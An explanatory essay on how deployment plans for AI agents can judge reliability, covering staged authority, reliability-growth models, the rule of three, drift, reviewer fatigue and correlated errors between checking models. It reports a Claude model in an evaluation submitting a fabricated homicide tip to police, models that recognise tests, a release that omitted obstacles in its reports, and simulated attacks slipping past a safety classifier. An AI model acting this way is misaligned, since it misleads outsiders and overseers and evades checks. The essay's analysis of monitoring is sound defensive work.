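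People can't share driving experience this way. A driver who gets a ticket for passing a school bus in Austin will probably stop for the next one, but the driver behind and the teenager who gets a license next week won't learn from that ticket.

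## What deployment plans can assume about reliability

Waymo tested its cars for years with a person ready to take over before it let them drive alone. Companies plan similar stages for office agents. For the first two months, a clerk might approve every invoice the agent books, then only those above $1,000 for the next four months, and after that just check a sample. Like a trainee on probation, the agent gets more authority because it has done more work.

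A deployment plan can fail even if the agent never gets worse. It may depend on improvement that nobody has arranged, or on a clean record that is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

### How people hand over control

Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action, though users could approve everything automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

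Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

That may well be right, but we can't tell from the data whether people interrupt at the right moments. People who reach 750 sessions are also the ones who liked the product enough to keep using it. And these figures track the users' experience. One programmer's 750 sessions did not make Claude Code more reliable, although new releases arrived in the meantime. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, and the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.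 Better models, better software and more skillful users could all have contributed.

In August 2026 Anthropic gave the agent more authority for most individual users and small teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a separate automated check, called a classifier, that reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Large companies kept the old default at first so that their administrators could review the change. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking for permission.

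Anthropic based this decision on tests of the classifier, including some by outside firms, rather than on how long people had been using the agent. Tests are a better basis than length of use, though the company was judging its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Failures that become rarer because somebody fixes them

Engineers have had formulas for improvement during testing since the 1960s. J. T. Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that when a machine under development was tested and repaired repeatedly, its average failure rate since the start of testing fell along a straight line on logarithmic scales:

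failures so far ÷ t = k · t^(−α)

Here t is the total operating time, k sets the starting level and α sets how fast failures become rarer. The Crow-AMSAA model, named after the statistician Larry Crow and the US Army agency where Crow worked, follows the same pattern. As ReliaWiki's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)* explains, it adds a statistical basis, so engineers can also calculate margins of error. With β = 1 − α, the model gives

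expected failures so far = k · t^β

current failure rate = β · k · t^(β−1)

Suppose an invoice agent fails ten times in its first 1,000 tasks, and β is 0.5. Its total failures then double each time its total tasks quadruple, so it has 20 failures after 4,000 tasks and 40 after 16,000. By then, its average failure rate since the start has fallen from 1% to 0.25%, and its current rate is half that average, or 0.125%.

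A machine's failures become rarer during testing because engineers find and remove their causes, not because the machine is practicing, though the decline looks like the power law of practice. ReliaWiki's *Crow Extended* states that causes engineers leave alone keep their failure rate, and that repairs can generally reduce failures only from causes that testing has exposed.

For example, suppose the invoice agent fails on ten tasks in every 1,000:

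- Four failures come from smudged scans, which the company decides to live with.
- Four come from day-first dates. Engineers add a fix that prevents three of the four.
- Two come from a scattering of rare causes that nobody has identified.

The repair lowers the rate from ten failures per 1,000 tasks to seven. Another year of use will not lower it further unless somebody finds and fixes more causes.

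Anthropic's classifier went through a cycle of this kind. Apollo Research gave Anthropic a set of simulated attacks that had got past the classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo then tested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Overall, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Using unseen attacks matters because a test on the original examples could not have shown whether the repair worked on other attacks.

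Improvement can also stop early. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, examines 14 sets of failure data and finds no growth in reliability in four of them. Where there was growth, it typically lasted only about six failures and ended between a quarter of the way and halfway through the test. After that, the failure rate stayed constant.

An agent's average failure rate since launch can keep falling after the agent has stopped improving. If an agent fails six times in its first 1,000 tasks and once in every 1,000 after that, its average failure rate is 0.6% after 1,000 tasks, 0.35% after 2,000 and 0.15% after 10,000. A deployment plan should therefore use the failure rate over recent tasks.

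A deployment plan should also distinguish demonstrated reliability from projected reliability. ReliaWiki defines the first as what engineers measure on the system as it stands at the end of a test, and the second as an estimate that allows for repairs still to come. A projection can help a company decide whether to wait for the next version, but it is a poor reason to give an agent more authority today, because the repairs may not work.

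### An error that nobody noticed for weeks

On July 18, 2026, a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. On a page about the murder, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to remember "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description.

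The police first heard about the tip when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Nobody could learn from the tip until somebody at Anthropic noticed it. The model's weights stayed the same, the engineers had no reason to tighten its instructions, and the police had nothing to complain about. Anyone tallying reported failures would have counted the run as a success. More errors like it would have lengthened the clean record, and planners relying on that record might have given the model more freedom.

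After finding the error, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. It also began changing its training. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The minimal impact in this case was partly luck, since the company had little reason to count on a spam filter.

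Even a deliberate search can miss errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an incident from January that a first search of the company's records missed and a later search found in August.

Office errors often go unnoticed too. If an agent books a March invoice to April and the supplier gets paid on time, nobody may ever look at the entry again. A company that counts only complaints will learn only about errors that annoy people, such as late payments.

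### What a clean record proves

Suppose the clerk has carefully checked 3,000 of the agent's bookings and found no errors. The agent may be perfect, but it may also have been lucky. If it has a 0.1% chance of error on each task, the chance of 3,000 correct tasks in a row is

0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05

An agent with that error rate would produce this clean record about one time in 20. By the usual 95% standard, 0.1% is therefore the highest rate that the record can't rule out. The general shortcut is the rule of three, which says that after n tasks without a failure,

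upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

| Tasks without a failure | Error rate that is still possible | Errors in a million tasks at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand errors in a million tasks may be tolerable if each one costs a few dollars to correct, but not if the agent is approving medicines. A single error in 3,000 tasks also raises the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate considerably, from 0.1% with no errors to about 0.16%.

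*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would need about 3 ÷ 1.09 × 100 million miles, or 275 million, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's driverless mileage is now close to that total, but many software versions drove those miles.

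The rule of three assumes that every failure is detected, that future tasks resemble past ones, and that failures are independent. The last assumption is doubtful for systematic errors. If an agent reads each supplier's invoices either correctly or incorrectly every time, then 3,000 invoices from 30 suppliers count as only 30 tests. The rule then gives 3 ÷ 30, so the agent could still misread the invoices of one new supplier in ten.

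Error counts also don't measure how bad the errors are. Rabanser and colleagues kept rule violations out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

### A new model, or the same model in a changed world

If a vendor replaces the model after 2,500 of those 3,000 tasks, only 500 of them tested the model now in use. On those tasks alone, the error rate could be as high as 0.6%. The other 2,500 still provide some evidence, because successive releases usually have a lot in common, but there is no standard formula for how much to discount them. New releases can also make particular errors more common, as when GPT-6.2 Astra more often failed to mention obstacles to its work.

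Reliability engineers have the same problem. According to ReliaSoft's *Crow-AMSAA (NHPP)*, the Crow-AMSAA model tracks reliability growth within one phase of testing, not across phases. CSIAC (2013), a US defense information center, warns in its handbook on software testing that if repairs have changed the system so much that the model no longer fits the data, engineers shouldn't use it to rate the latest version or predict later ones.

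A company can save its 3,000 invoices with the correct bookings and test a new model on all of them before switching, which would take too long with a new clerk. The test would reveal many abilities that the new model had lost, but it wouldn't catch errors on kinds of invoice missing from the saved set.

Models may also distinguish such a test from real use. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that this has become more common and that reliable testing before release has become harder. This is less of a worry when the test uses real invoices in the usual format.

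A model can become less accurate even if nobody changes it. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a widely used model that warned staff when patients might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, made by the software company Epic, was raising too many false alarms. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, attributes this to the pandemic, which had changed the mix of patients.

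Wong and colleagues found a similar change at 24 American hospitals in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021). Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, because patients with COVID-19 were often very ill.

Staff notice this kind of drift quickly because false alarms interrupt them. If the model had begun to miss patients with sepsis, there would have been fewer alarms, and somebody would have had to compare its warnings with later diagnoses to find the problem. An invoice agent could also drift unnoticed after a change in tax law, since every booking could still look normal.

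### Checkers who relax

A plan that relies on a person to catch some of the agent's errors can fail, because people pay less attention when they rarely find anything wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 professional testers worked on programming tasks and approved or rejected the agent's requests. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

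The testers were working on someone else's project and had little to lose, so people guarding their own code may do better. Still, Claude Code's ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but it does mean that people get little practice at saying no. When the agent presents a whole plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they examine a few important decisions more carefully than many small ones.

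Rarity alone can make people miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had participants look for tools in pictures of cluttered objects, a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did.

An agent's progress can be cancelled out if its reviewer misses a larger share of errors as they become rarer. Suppose an agent gets 5% of invoices wrong and the clerk checking them misses 10% of the errors, so 0.5% of the invoices end up wrong in the accounts. If the agent improves to 1% wrong, but the clerk, who now seldom finds anything, begins to miss half of the errors, the share of wrong invoices in the accounts is still 0.5%.

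Relaxed checking also makes a clean record weaker evidence of reliability. In the example of 3,000 clean bookings, the clerk would have noticed every error. If the clerk caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the same record would be consistent with an error rate of about 0.74% (0.1% ÷ 0.136), or more than 7,000 errors in a million tasks.

A company can measure the share of errors a clerk catches by planting some, much as Anthropic's study did. If it slips 100 wrong invoices into the clerk's pile and the clerk finds 60 of them, along with 30 real errors, then there were probably about 50 real errors in total. This estimate only works if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Planting errors should also help the clerk stay attentive, because it gives them something to find.

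### Checkers who make the same mistakes

A second model can miss the same errors as the model it checks, but it may have an advantage over a clerk who gets bored or tired. In Anthropic's study, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and its performance didn't decline in long sessions.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 invoices, an error rate of 10%. A reviewing model that misses 10% of errors in general would leave ten, reducing the error rate to 1%. But if it is the same kind of model as the agent and misses 60% of the errors that its own kind makes, it would leave 60, and the error rate would fall only to 6%. Repeating the review would not help much, because this kind of model can't detect most of the remaining errors.

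The 60% in the example is invented, but shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time. Accurate models shared errors even when they came from different companies, so buying the two best models from two companies doesn't guarantee independent answers.

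Kim and colleagues measured agreement between answers, which is not quite the same as how often a reviewer misses mistakes. A model checking an answer may detect a mistake that it would have made itself. But it could easily approve the nonexistent package names that models from several companies all generate.

People and software can also miss the same things. Anthropic's classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers caught only six of those (5%), compared with 137 of the 937 that the classifier blocked (15%). The commands the classifier missed were evidently harder for people to recognize too. Using both checks would have reduced the misses from 116 to 110.

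A different kind of checker is usually more valuable than another of the same kind. For example, looking up a package name in the registry doesn't depend on how a model reads the text, and neither does comparing an invoice total with the purchase order or the bank payment.

### Rules for systems that change after release

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Makers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use.

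For systems that keep learning after release, the article separately requires developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. This risk resembles that of an agent saving its own wrong answers and copying them later. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the developer planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

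The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar system for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain a model that reads X-rays to work with a new scanner, and to release the new version only if it still finds at least 90% of fractures in a fixed set of test images. Changing the model to detect a different disease would normally need a separate review.

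Both sets of rules allow a system to improve, but its maker has to say in advance what will change and how the result will be tested. Neither lets a maker assume that a system gets better just because people use it. An ordinary invoice agent would usually fall outside both, but a company could take the same approach by listing which updates it will accept automatically and which test each one must pass.

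### When a plan can count on improvement

It is reasonable to forecast fewer errors next year if somebody is responsible for reducing them. That person has to find errors without relying on the agent's own reports or customers' complaints, for example by having an attentive person check a random sample against the original documents. Each error then has to lead to a change in the notes, the software or the model, and the change has to work on cases other than those used to design it. If the vendor makes the repairs, the customer needs some assurance that its corrections reach the vendor and affect the repairs.

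A deployment plan should treat any expected improvement as a forecast, not a fact. The agent's authority should depend on the current version's measured error rate on the current kind of work. A good record on domestic invoices doesn't show that an agent can book foreign ones, just as Waymo's record on city streets doesn't cover freeways. The plan should also specify what could return the agent to the previous stage of authority, such as a new model, a new tax law or a jump in the sampled error rate.

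The rule of three is a good reason to widen authority gradually. After n clean tasks, the error rate is probably below 3 ÷ n, so another n tasks should produce no more than about three errors on average, whether n is 300 or 300,000. A company that goes straight from 3,000 clean tasks to a million might get a thousand errors before it understands what is wrong. If it doubled its total at each stage instead, it would reach a million in nine stages.

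Deploying in small stages also exposes an agent to situations that no designer thought of while few customers can be harmed. But the calculation works only if n counts only tasks that somebody has checked, and checking half a million invoices would use up most of the savings. If the AI system already makes fewer errors than the people it would replace, each month of delay also means more errors. Anthropic could reasonably argue that waiting another year to introduce its classifier would have left users relying on their own approvals, which protect them less.

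Gradual deployment also does little about errors that are very rare and very harmful. An agent that deletes the accounts once in 100,000 tasks will probably pass every stage up to 50,000 tasks. Limiting what the agent can do is a better safeguard against such errors. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If an office agent's work is similar, a person could approve every irreversible action, about eight in 1,000, and let the agent do the rest alone. That is few enough for the person to read each one carefully, though someone would still have to insert an occasional bad action to check that they do.
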